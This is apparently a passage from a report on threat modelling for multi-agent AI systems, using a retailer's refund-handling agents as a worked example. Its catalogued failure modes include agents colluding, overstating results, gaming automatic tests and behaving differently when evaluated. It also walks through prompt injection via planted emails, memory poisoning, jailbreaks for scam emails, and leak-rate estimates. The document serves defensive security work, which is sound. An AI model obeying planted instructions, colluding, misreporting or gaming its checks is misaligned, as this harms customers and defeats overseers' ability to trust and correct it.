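The delay fits the three properties less well. Services Australia, which runs the portal, learned of the breach only in September, about three months after it happened. The late notice did not itself disclose, alter or stop anything, but the agency couldn't respond until it knew about the breach. The Directorate's guidance has a separate category for accountability risks, and the delay seems a good reason to keep it.

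The gym reports describe one assistant, and the accounts of the Medicare breach do not show that interaction between agents caused it, so neither incident is evidence about groups of agents. Both incidents do show that a team can miss a threat by starting from a list of attackers, since nobody set out to harm the gym or the portal. A team can also miss a threat by listing only its own company's assets, because the harm in both cases fell on someone else. If the retailer tells its orchestrator to get replacement kettles as fast as possible, the assets at risk include the supplier's order book and other customers' orders.

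### The dispute over misuse

Suppose a customer persuades the retailer's orchestrator to break its instructions and write convincing scam emails, then sends them from a private account. The retailer's records are intact, none of its data has leaked, and the desk is still answering customers, but the emails harm the people who receive them.

NIST (2025) gives this kind of attack its own category, "misuse enablement", in its classification of attacks on AI systems, alongside attacks on availability, integrity and privacy. In misuse enablement, an attacker deliberately gets around technical restrictions that the owner has placed on a system's use, including restrictions meant to prevent outputs that could harm other people. NIST considers this objective especially relevant to generative AI. It also notes that attackers often use the same techniques for different misuses, so a team can study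 the techniques without listing every possible misuse.

In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences and adopted a classification similar to NIST's, but treated misuse as part of integrity. They concede that a jailbreak, an attack that gets a model to ignore its safety rules, may leave the model's files unchanged, when altered files would be the clearest sign of lost integrity. They still count a successful jailbreak as a loss of integrity because, they argue, it breaks the system's security mechanisms and makes its behaviour unpredictable and different from what its developers intended.

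NIST's definitions give Moia and colleagues some support. NIST describes an integrity violation as forcing a system to fall short of its intended objectives and produce output that suits the attacker, and the scam emails meet that description. They are also a loss of integrity as the term is used here, since it covers agents' actions. So the case for a separate category is practical. A team that starts from the retailer's own assets will probably not think of scam victims unless an item on its checklist prompts it to.

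Counting misuse as a loss of integrity also makes the label less informative. Moia and colleagues give "LLM misuse" as the attacker's goal both for jailbreaks and for poisoning the documents that a model searches. At the retailer, the scam emails and a false refund policy would then come under the same goal, although they harm different people and different controls would help. If a team goes further and counts any unintended behaviour as lost integrity, the three properties cover almost everything by definition, and the team learns very little from the claim that they are enough.

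Neither approach deals well with misuse that breaks no restriction. If the retailer never told the orchestrator not to write letters for customers, a fraudster who asks it for a realistic debt notice hasn't bypassed anything. An attacker may also be able to split a forbidden job among several agents, each handling a part its own rules allow. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt warn that monitoring each agent separately will miss this. The retailer has to decide what the desk as a whole may produce, as well as what each agent may do.

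### Seven kinds of system-level failure

Yang and colleagues group the consequences of attacks on multi-agent systems into seven families, and one attack can fall into several. The survey doesn't sort the families by the three properties, but most have a natural place:

| Risk family | What goes wrong | Closest property |
|---|---|---|
| Containment failure | Harmful influence escapes the agent or task where it started and keeps working elsewhere | Depends on the effect; the spreading blockage in CORBA is a loss of availability |
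| Loss of independence | Agents that should give separate evidence come to depend on each other or on a common source | None, until a decision goes wrong |
| Collective-decision integrity failure | An attacker changes a vote or another group decision | Integrity |
| Trajectory and goal integrity failure | Interaction diverts agents from a protected objective, past an authorised limit | Integrity |
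| Cross-principal confidentiality breach | Protected information reaches an unauthorised participant, group or observer | Confidentiality |
| Transitive authorisation failure | Instructions or rights passed between agents take effect outside their original purpose | Integrity if the action changes something, confidentiality if it reveals something |
| Availability and resource-isolation failure | One party's use of shared resources degrades the service for others | Availability |

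Containment and authorisation failures are hard to classify under the three properties because they describe how harm spreads, while the loss depends on what the harm reaches. This is a reason to record both the route and the loss for each threat. If the retailer wrote only "integrity" beside a planted email, it might repair the false record and leave open the route the email took.

The trajectory and goals family belongs under integrity only if someone has stated the objective and its limits. The survey sets the same condition for losses of accuracy. Without it, any disappointing result could count as an integrity failure. Yang and colleagues found less direct evidence for this family than for manipulated group decisions or attacks that spread.

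Loss of independence is the failure that does not fit under confidentiality, integrity or availability. Suppose two of the retailer's agents review every refund over $200, and the retailer moves both to the same new model. Each reviewer is as accurate as before, but they now make exactly the same mistakes, so the retailer is paying for a second review that adds no protection. No information has leaked or changed, the service is running, and the retailer authorised the move. In a month without false claims, nobody could detect the loss from the results.

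A defender of the three properties could reply that this is only a vulnerability until a false claim gets past both reviewers, which would be a loss of integrity. That reply fits NIST's distinction between vulnerabilities and harm, and it preserves the claim about naming losses. But a team that waits for a loss discovers the problem too late. Yang and colleagues count lost independence as a failure in its own right, because the group's agreement no longer means what the company thinks it means.

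Captured agents can also destroy independence deliberately by colluding. In either case, the retailer can treat its reviewers' independence as an asset and write down what that independence requires, such as different models and no shared summary. Moving both reviewers to one model would then break a written rule, and someone could notice the breach before a false claim arrived.

### STRIDE's six categories

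Before they had AI agents, security teams already used checklists that covered more than these three properties. One is Microsoft's STRIDE, an acronym for six kinds of threat. The table applies STRIDE to one threat at the retailer. A stranger sends an email containing an instruction to pay a $400 refund that nobody owes, the intake agent includes the instruction in the summary it writes to the shared memory, and the refund agent pays.

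| STRIDE category | Related property | In the false refund |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity, part of integrity in US law | The planted note passes for an instruction from the orchestrator |
| Tampering | Integrity | A stranger's words change what the shared memory contains |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation, part of integrity in US law | Nobody can show which email led to the payment |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | None, unless a reply includes another customer's details |
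| Denial of service | Availability | None directly |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation, which all three properties depend on | A stranger gets the use of the refund agent's right to pay |

Half of the categories restate the three properties as threats. The others cover false identities, missing evidence and borrowed rights, which a team could overlook if it wrote only "integrity" beside this threat. Repudiation would also have drawn attention to another example in the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, in which a malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, so it deletes records that investigators might need.

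Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, considers STRIDE a good starting point but too narrow for agents. He argues that it lacks categories for attacks on machine learning, such as poisoned training data, represents autonomous behaviour poorly, and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents. Huang was introducing his own alternative, MAESTRO, so he had an interest in finding gaps. Poisoned training data could reasonably go under tampering. His criticism is stronger as a claim that the word "tampering" may not prompt a team to think of training data.

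### Lists of known attacks

Threat catalogues help a team think of attacks it might miss if it used only broad categories. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies the organisation's existing list of AI agent threats to multi-agent systems. In that list's terms, the retailer's false refund involves memory poisoning, intent manipulation and tool misuse. These names are more useful than "integrity" for choosing defences because each corresponds to something the team can inspect: the shared memory, the refund agent's instructions and the payment tool.

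MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the American research organisation MITRE, arranges attacks on AI by the attacker's goal at each stage and lists techniques for each goal. The planted email would be listed as indirect prompt injection, and the payment as financial harm. ATLAS also includes reports of attacks on real systems. NIST cites one involving VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious software. Someone uploaded many similar samples of one ransomware family, which caused the whole family to be misclassified.

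Recorded cases help a team argue that a threat is realistic, but new kinds of attack have no record yet. Because ATLAS is about adversaries, a team that used it alone would also have little reason to think of the gym's waiting list.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

In MAESTRO, a team divides the system into seven layers of technology, looks for threats in each, and then looks for threats that cross between them. The false refund touches most of the layers:

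| Layer | The false refund at that layer |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model obeys text that it should treat as data |
| 2. Data operations | The planted note stays in the shared memory |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The software passes on a summary without checking where it came from |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Nothing specific to this threat |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The logs don't connect the payment to the email |
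| 6. Security and compliance | No control requires anyone to approve the refund |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The refund agent uses its payment tool for a stranger |

The layers help a team assign work, because different people usually look after the model, the data store and the logs. Looking across layers can also reveal attacks that spread from one technology to another. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure that runs an agent and plants false data in the agent's store, which corrupts the next version of the model when it is trained on that data.

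The layers are less helpful for an attack that travels between agents. All four of the retailer's agents have the same position in the stack, so a message from the orchestrator to the refund agent need not cross a layer. A team could fill in the whole table and still have no map of which agents instruct which. Huang covers this in a separate list of common designs and their threats. In a hierarchy, for instance, an attacker could take over a higher-level agent and use it to control those below. A team using MAESTRO therefore needs that list, or a map of the agents, as well as the layers.

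### Attack trees

An attack tree begins with one harmful outcome and works backwards through the steps that could produce it. Some steps are alternatives, and others must all happen. The retailer's false refund needs four possible steps:

- *S*: the intake agent's summary carries the planted instruction into the shared memory.
- *O*: the orchestrator reads the summary and instructs the refund agent to pay.
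- *M*: the refund agent reads the note in the shared memory and acts on it directly.
- *P*: the payment service accepts the request.

The refund goes out if

*S* and (*O* or *M*) and *P*

Blocking *O*, perhaps with a better model for the orchestrator, leaves the route through *M* open. The retailer can stop the attack by blocking *S*, by blocking *P*, or by blocking both *O* and *M*. Nobody can yet guarantee that an agent will keep every planted instruction out of its summary, so the most dependable place to stop the attack is the payment service, where ordinary software can refuse a request. None of the lists of categories leads to that conclusion by itself, because they describe the parts of the attack but not which parts are alternatives.

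A tree covers only the outcome at its root and the routes to it that its builders think of. For the cascade scenario, a team could start with "an outsider obtains our stored documents" and work backwards to a malicious tool, but someone would still have to suggest that agents choose tools differently under strain. The six pairs of properties could prompt that suggestion, and the tree could then show what else must happen before the documents leak.

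### Gaps in the OWASP guide

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared the OWASP guide with 17 kinds of threat drawn from research on multi-agent security. They judged that the guide left out ten and covered seven only partly. Because they selected the 17 as proposed additions, these numbers do not measure how much of the whole subject the guide covers. The ten omissions include:

- Delegation pressure: a planning agent forces a task through although the agent that checks the work objects.
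- Unsafe delegation: a checking agent inherits permissions meant for others and starts carrying out tasks itself.
- Persuasive framing: an agent's confident tone leads the checking agent to approve faulty work.
- Metric overfitting: agents learn to include the keywords that an automatic test looks for, without doing the task.
- Context confusion: an agent that reads messages from several others on a shared board mixes up their roles.

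The partly covered threats include a checking agent that accepts everything to keep the group's success rate high, and a working agent that overstates its results so that nobody reverses them. In both cases a check stops being independent, which can also happen through delegation pressure or persuasive framing. Loss of independence fits the three properties worst, and it also accounts for several of the gaps in a guide written specifically for groups of agents. The retailer should closely examine any point where one agent approves another's work.

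Some of the other additions are debatable. Agents that satisfy a test without doing the task may just be performing poorly, and under Yang and colleagues' rule this is a security failure only if it breaks a stated limit. A longer list of properties can therefore fill a threat model with quality problems that another team is responsible for.

Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt compared categories, and Huang compared methods by their design, but neither measured whether a team finds more real threats with a longer list. A company could test this by preparing drawings of two of its own deployments, each with ten known weaknesses, and having two teams analyse both. One team would use only the three properties on the first drawing and add MAESTRO or the OWASP list on the second. The other team would do the reverse, so that a difference in skill between the teams wouldn't be mistaken for a difference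 between methods. At least three of the weaknesses in each drawing should depend on a connection between agents, because otherwise a method that finds only faults in individual agents would score well. The company should also count the hours and the false alarms, since finding one more weakness may not justify an extra week of work for every small change.

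## Rating threats and deciding whether to connect the system

A team will probably find more threats than it can fix before launch, whatever method it uses. It then has to judge how much harm each threat could do, and how likely that harm is, to decide what the agents may connect to and on what terms.

### Impact levels

Under NIST's 2004 standard for US federal agencies, a team rates the impact of a security failure as low, moderate or high, with separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

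| Impact | Effect on the organisation's work | Damage and financial loss | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Main functions continue, noticeably less effectively | Minor | Minor |
| Moderate | Main functions continue, much less effectively | Significant | Significant, but not life-threatening |
| High | At least one main function stops | Major | Death or life-threatening injury |

A system often holds several types of information, so the team rates each type and takes the highest rating for each property. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds sensor readings and routine office records. The readings don't need to be confidential, but a loss of their integrity or availability would have a high impact. The office records rate low on all three properties. The system therefore rates low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The plant's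 managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because an outsider could also learn how the control system works.

To keep the procedure simple, NIST rates only information and assumes that these ratings cover the worst case for the whole system. That assumption is unsafe for agents. The retailer's refund agent handles little except order numbers and amounts, but it can send money. The retailer should therefore rate what each agent can do as well as the information it handles.

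Here is one threat to each property at the retailer, rated for the desk as first planned, with no limits on the agents' access:

| Property | Threat | Impact | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | A planted email gets the records agent to fetch the whole customer database and the orchestrator to send it to a stranger | High | Nobody can recall the data, and a leaked address could endanger a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner |
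| Integrity | Planted emails get the refund agent to pay claims that the retailer doesn't owe | Moderate | A thief could reuse a working email until someone noticed, but the retailer would survive the loss |
| Availability | A planted instruction keeps the agents passing a task around for a day | Low | Customers wait longer, but employees can pay urgent claims and the shop keeps selling |

The ratings depend on scale. A week-long outage would leave a backlog of about 5,600 claims and probably raise the availability rating to moderate. The confidentiality rating would fall if the records agent could look up only one order at a time.

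### What a single overall rating hides

Federal agencies then merge the three ratings into one. Under NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems* (2006), the highest of the three becomes the level of the whole system and determines the minimum set of controls. NIST's reason is that the properties depend on one another, so a failure of one usually affects the others.

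Merging the three ratings into one discards a lot of information. Three properties with three levels each give 27 possible combinations, of which one counts as low overall, seven as moderate and 19 as high. Two of NIST's own examples from 2004 would both count as high, although a police force's investigative files rate high for confidentiality and moderate for the rest, while the power plant rates moderate for confidentiality and high for the rest. Shutting down at the first sign of an intruder might suit the police files but could be dangerous at the power plant.

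*Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), an instruction from the US Committee on National Security Systems, keeps the three ratings separate instead of merging them, so that agencies can match controls to the property that needs them and make fewer adjustments later. Civilian agencies can still adjust their controls after merging the ratings, so the main drawback of merging is the extra work.

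The retailer's desk rates high for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability. If the desk had only a single overall rating of high, the retailer might pay for a standby copy of the customer database to guard against outages that do little harm, and the copy would give thieves a second place to steal the data. Separate ratings avoid that mistake. The retailer can still allow for NIST's point about dependence by listing each knock-on failure as a separate threat.

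### Likelihood over many queries

A small chance of failure adds up when agents handle thousands of requests. If each query has a chance *p* of causing a leak, and the queries are independent, the chance of at least one leak in *n* queries is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

In OMNI-LEAK, Naik and colleagues measured a leak rate of one in 500 queries for one model. At that rate, the chance of at least one leak is 63% within 500 queries and 98% within 2,000. They warn that this rate could expose a 100-person company's data within five days, which is consistent with each person making one query per day.

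The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single success in 500 runs. Its 95% confidence interval goes from about one in 20,000 to one in 90, so the chance of a leak within 500 queries could be from 3% to more than 99%.

The formula also needs the right *n*. The rate applies to queries that meet planted text, and most of the retailer's emails contain none. Suppose that one email in 1,000 is hostile. At 1,000 claims a day, the retailer would receive 365 hostile emails a year. If each had a one-in-500 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in the year would be

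1 − (0.998)³⁶⁵ ≈ 52%

To bring that below 5%, the retailer would need each hostile email to succeed less than once in about 7,100 attempts. Such a low rate is hard to establish by testing. When *n* independent attack tests produce no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The retailer would need about 21,000 tests without a leak, and the result would apply only to the kinds of attack it had tried. It is much easier to limit what a successful attack can reach.

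### Attackers who adapt

Independence means that the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. An attacker who learns from failures breaks that assumption, because *p* changes from one attempt to the next:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Suppose an attacker makes 250 attempts, each with a one-in-500 chance of success, then finds better wording and makes another 250, each with a one-in-50 chance. The chance of at least one success is 99.6%, compared with 63% if the wording had never improved. An average success rate can also understate the risk when some types of text work better than others. For the model with the one-in-500 result, the only success came from a type that made up three of the ten texts Naik and colleagues tried. An attacker who used only that type would have succeeded once in 150 attempts, though this estimate also rests on a single success.

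Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. If the retailer's staff notice the first attempt and block it, later copies of the same email will fail. If a text never works on a particular model, sending it 500 times achieves nothing. The formula therefore works best for accidents and for unchanging attacks that many people encounter separately. Against a determined attacker, it is safer to assume that one attempt will eventually succeed.

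### Why published success rates don't transfer

Many papers report an attack success rate, but it may not be a suitable value for *p* because papers define it differently. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations of multi-agent security and found 13 that computed such a rate, with different units and different conditions for success. A rate of 60% in one study may describe a different event from 60% in another, so readers can rank or average the two only if the definitions match.

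One test at the retailer could produce three different rates. Suppose the team sends 100 emails containing planted instructions through the four agents. The intake agent obeys the instructions in 60 runs. The orchestrator also obeys them in 18 of those 60, and the refund agent pays in 12 of those 18.

| What the team counts | Result | "Attack success rate" |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which any agent obeyed the planted text | 60 of 100 | 60% |
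| Agents that obeyed it | 90 of 400 | 22.5% |
| Runs in which money left the company | 12 of 100 | 12% |

Only the last figure estimates how often an attack costs the retailer money, though the counts at each stage show where attacks stop. The orchestrator rejected most of the planted instructions that reached it, but the refund agent paid two-thirds of the requests that the orchestrator passed on. A check on payments would therefore add protection where the system has little. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting results at each stage whenever a study makes claims about how an attack spreads.

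Published studies may also omit details a company needs to judge whether its own system is similar. Of the 44 evaluations, 32 gave information about the models and only 18 gave the exact number of agents. The 42 that kept the set of agents fixed also don't represent a desk whose orchestrator can create extra agents on a busy day.

Yang and colleagues also caution that a successful attack in a laboratory doesn't show that the failure is common in real deployments. The retailer can use a published rate to decide which attacks to try and to see which designs did better in the same test, but it has to get *p* from its own system and the share of hostile emails from its own mailbox.

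### Controls that work against each other

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends logging almost everything agents do, including the prompts they receive, their tool calls, their use of memory and their reasoning. Investigators need these records to find out which email led to a payment. But at 1,000 claims a day, a full log would soon hold the addresses and complaints of a large share of the retailer's customers, and anyone who could read it could get that data without attacking the agents. Yang and colleagues make the same point about wide monitoring. CNSS warns that personal data in audit logs creates a privacy risk, and it requires system owners to consult a privacy official before they adopt security controls that could create such a risk.

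The retailer could keep two logs. A long-lasting one would record which agent acted, on which order and under which rule. The other would hold the full text of messages, encrypted and open only to investigators, and software would delete each entry after 30 days. Some incidents take longer than that to discover, however. After the three-month delay in the Medicare case, for example, this second log would have been empty. The retailer could reduce the problem by keeping the text longer for claims that led to a payment or a blocked request. It should also have ordinary software write both logs, since the Directorate advises against giving agents write access to them.

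Stopping whenever something looks doubtful protects integrity but can make the service unavailable. In the same list, the Directorate recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and that systems keep working partially when some functions fail. A system can follow both recommendations by stopping only the doubtful action. For example, a suspicious refund can wait for an employee while the intake agent continues to record new claims.

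Referring claims to employees works only if they can review them as fast as they arrive. If employees can review 200 claims a day and the desk receives 1,000, the queue will grow whenever the agents refer more than one in five. Reid and colleagues describe how people who face too many approval requests begin to approve them by reflex. An overcautious rule can therefore weaken integrity as well as availability. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing or pausing less important agents when the queue exceeds it. They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

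Extra copies of data keep a service running when one copy fails, but they also give a thief more chances to steal the data. Suppose each copy of the customer database is down 1% of the time and has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the other copies. With three copies, the chance that all are down at once falls to one in a million, while the chance that at least one is stolen in a year rises from 1% to about 3%. Encryption reduces the risk of theft, but the company then has to protect the key and keep it available.

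The right answer to each of these conflicts depends on the company, and the three separate ratings help to find it. The retailer rated confidentiality high and availability low, so it should keep one encrypted backup and accept a slower recovery. A hospital that needs patients' records within seconds might reasonably choose three live copies.

### A five-part test of one control

Yang and colleagues ask which attack path a defence interrupts, what it can observe, what it can change and when, what it has to trust, and what people can still repair if it fails. These five questions help a team notice when a control protects less than its name suggests.

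Suppose the retailer adds a check to its payment service, run by ordinary software. The check allows a refund only if the order exists and has no earlier refund, the amount exceeds neither the price paid nor $50, and the money goes back to the original payment method. It also stops payments once the day's refunds reach $2,000 and sends further claims to employees.

| Part of the test | Answer for the payment check |
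|---|---|
| Path | It covers every route that ends in a payment, whether the instruction came through the orchestrator or the shared memory. It doesn't cover gift vouchers that the orchestrator could send by email. |
| Observation | It sees the order, the amount and the destination. It can't see the customer's email or tell whether the kettle was really broken. |
| Intervention | It acts before the money leaves, which matters because a refund is hard to take back. |
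| Trust | It relies on the order database being correct and on nobody else holding the payment credentials. |
| Recovery | Staff can compare each day's payments with the orders and stop further losses. A false note in the shared memory stays there until someone removes it. |

The test reveals two jobs the retailer might have missed. The retailer has to either stop the orchestrator from issuing vouchers or put the same limits on those vouchers. It also has to make sure no agent can edit orders, because an attacker who could create a false order would get past most of the check.

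A dishonest customer can still claim that a working kettle is broken, as customers could before the retailer had any agents. But false refunds can cost at most $2,000 a day in total, so the impact of the integrity threat falls from moderate to low. An attacker could use up the daily limit to delay honest claims, a weakness common to resource limits. The retailer can accept that because it rated a short delay as low impact.

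### Tests, stages and rollback

The Directorate recommends giving agents access and independence in stages, and taking them away again if something fails. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend starting with few agents and few permitted actions in an isolated test system, then making the tests more realistic. The retailer could use four stages, with numbers that suit small refunds:

| Stage | What the agents may do | What must happen before the next stage |
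|---|---|---|
| 1. Test copy | Handle invented claims with no live connections | The payment check refuses every forbidden request, and the agents settle at least 95% of honest claims correctly |
| 2. Silent trial | Propose decisions on real claims, with personal details removed, while employees do the work | The agents make 3,000 proposals without a serious error |
| 3. Approval | Prepare refunds and replies that an employee must approve | Employees catch at least 19 of 20 planted errors at a normal workload |
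| 4. Limited independence | Pay refunds within the payment check's limits | Any wider access needs a new analysis |

A run of 3,000 proposals without a serious error suggests a true error rate of at most about 0.1%. At 365,000 claims a year, that would be up to 365 errors, or at most $18,250 if each led to a $50 refund. The retailer can compare this with the current cost of its employees' mistakes. The estimate covers only ordinary work, so attacks need separate tests.

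In those tests, the people playing the attacker should be able to see why an attempt failed and try again. The team should add chaos tests, which Reid and colleagues also recommend, to see whether the system limits a fault or makes it worse. The Directorate warns that agents may behave differently when someone is evaluating them, so passing these tests doesn't prove the system is safe. This is a good reason to put the firmest limits in ordinary software, which works the same way whether or not it is being tested.

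Before the third stage, the retailer should rehearse a rollback. An employee would first withdraw the agents' credentials, because an agent might ignore or never receive an instruction to stop. The next steps are to shut down any agents that other agents have created, restore a clean memory and check recent payments against orders. The rehearsal should end with proof that the records are correct again, which Yang and colleagues count as part of recovery.

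Rollback can't retrieve a sent email or, in many cases, a payment. The retailer should therefore give the agents read access before write access, and allow internal actions before any that reach a customer. It should also decide in advance which events will send the agents back a stage, such as a single disclosure of a customer's details to the wrong person or any payment outside the limits.

Some changes should reopen the analysis even if nothing has gone wrong:

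- a new model, or a new version of the current one
- a new tool, data source or memory system
- a new agent, or permission for agents to create others
- a higher spending limit or a large rise in the number of claims
- customers or suppliers who start using agents of their own, which could move the desk into another governance tier

The last of these can happen without any decision by the retailer. Reid and colleagues describe a booking agent that passes its tests in a marketplace with a handful of other agents. Six months later it may compete with dozens, and the old results no longer apply. They recommend comparing the agent's behaviour with its earlier behaviour and updating the tests regularly. The retailer could rerun the same 200 claims every week to detect changes in its agents, and write new attacks every few months to keep up with outside changes.

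### Whether agents should do sensitive work at all

The agencies' May 2026 guidance advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It justifies this by arguing that security tools and standards for agents are immature and that current evaluations only partly capture real conditions, which makes it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. Until that changes, it advises organisations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. It also suggests considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value.

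Reid and colleagues are more open to wider use. They argue that the right controls depend on the likelihood and severity of harm in each deployment. A company may accept more frequent failures if each does little damage, but should use more and stronger controls where failures could do serious harm. It may also conclude that no available controls are enough. They cite agents that already settle simple insurance claims for Allianz and customer-service agents authorised to give refunds at the broadcaster SiriusXM. These examples show that companies are willing to use agents this way, but not how safe the agents are.

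The two positions are closer than they look. The agencies also recommend human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, so they presumably expect some organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks. According to Reid and colleagues, many systems with open-ended powers never get past the experimental stage, because risk assessors won't approve behaviour they can't describe in advance. The usual solution is to narrow what the agents can do until an assessor can list it.

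Narrowing agents' permissions works better for money than for personal data. A $50 cap makes a refund a low-risk action, whoever requests it. A customer's home address remains sensitive however few agents can see it, so the best protection is to keep it away from the agents. The case for wider use is therefore strong where software can enforce a limit on the loss, and much weaker where one disclosure does permanent harm.

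### The decision for each connection

The retailer can now decide about each connection separately. The table describes the fourth stage, after the agents have passed the earlier ones.

| Connection | Decision | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Support mailbox | Limit | The intake agent can read new emails but not send or delete them. It passes on only an order number and a reason from a fixed list. |
| Customer database | Limit | The records agent can look up one order per claim and sees the price, date and refund status. It can't see names or addresses, or change anything. |
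| Payment service | Limit | The refund agent can pay only what the payment check allows. Employees handle larger claims. |
| Outgoing email | Limit | The orchestrator chooses from fixed replies, and software sends them to the address on the order. An employee must approve anything else. |
| Shared memory | Hold back | Each claim gets its own record, which contains only fixed fields and closes with the claim. |
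| Suppliers' ordering agents | Hold back | Employees order replacement goods until the retailer has an agreement on testing, logs and disputes. |

Anyone can send email to the mailbox, and no filter will catch every planted instruction. The retailer can still connect it because an intake agent that followed such an instruction could pass on only a wrong order number or a wrong reason. At worst, someone who had bought the item would get up to $50 back on their own card.

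The database has the strictest terms because it had the only high rating. The agents can't fetch names or addresses from it, so they can't send the customer list to anyone, and the confidentiality impact of that connection falls to low. The fixed replies also stop the agents from putting customer data in their messages. They prevent vouchers and scam emails too, but customers with unusual problems will wait longer for an employee.

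The shared memory offers the least benefit for its risk. Its main purpose was to give the agents a customer's history, but the order record already shows whether the retailer has paid a refund. Removing the memory stops a planted note from reaching the refund agent directly and prevents an old note from affecting a new claim.

One conflict with the agencies' advice remains, because the intake agent still does sensitive work. Customers put personal details in their emails, and automatic redaction would miss some of them. A retailer that wanted to follow the advice strictly could replace the mailbox with a web form where customers enter an order number and choose a reason from a menu. The form would remove strangers' free text from most claims. Ordinary software could then check the order and pay small refunds without any agent, and employees could answer the emails that still arrived.
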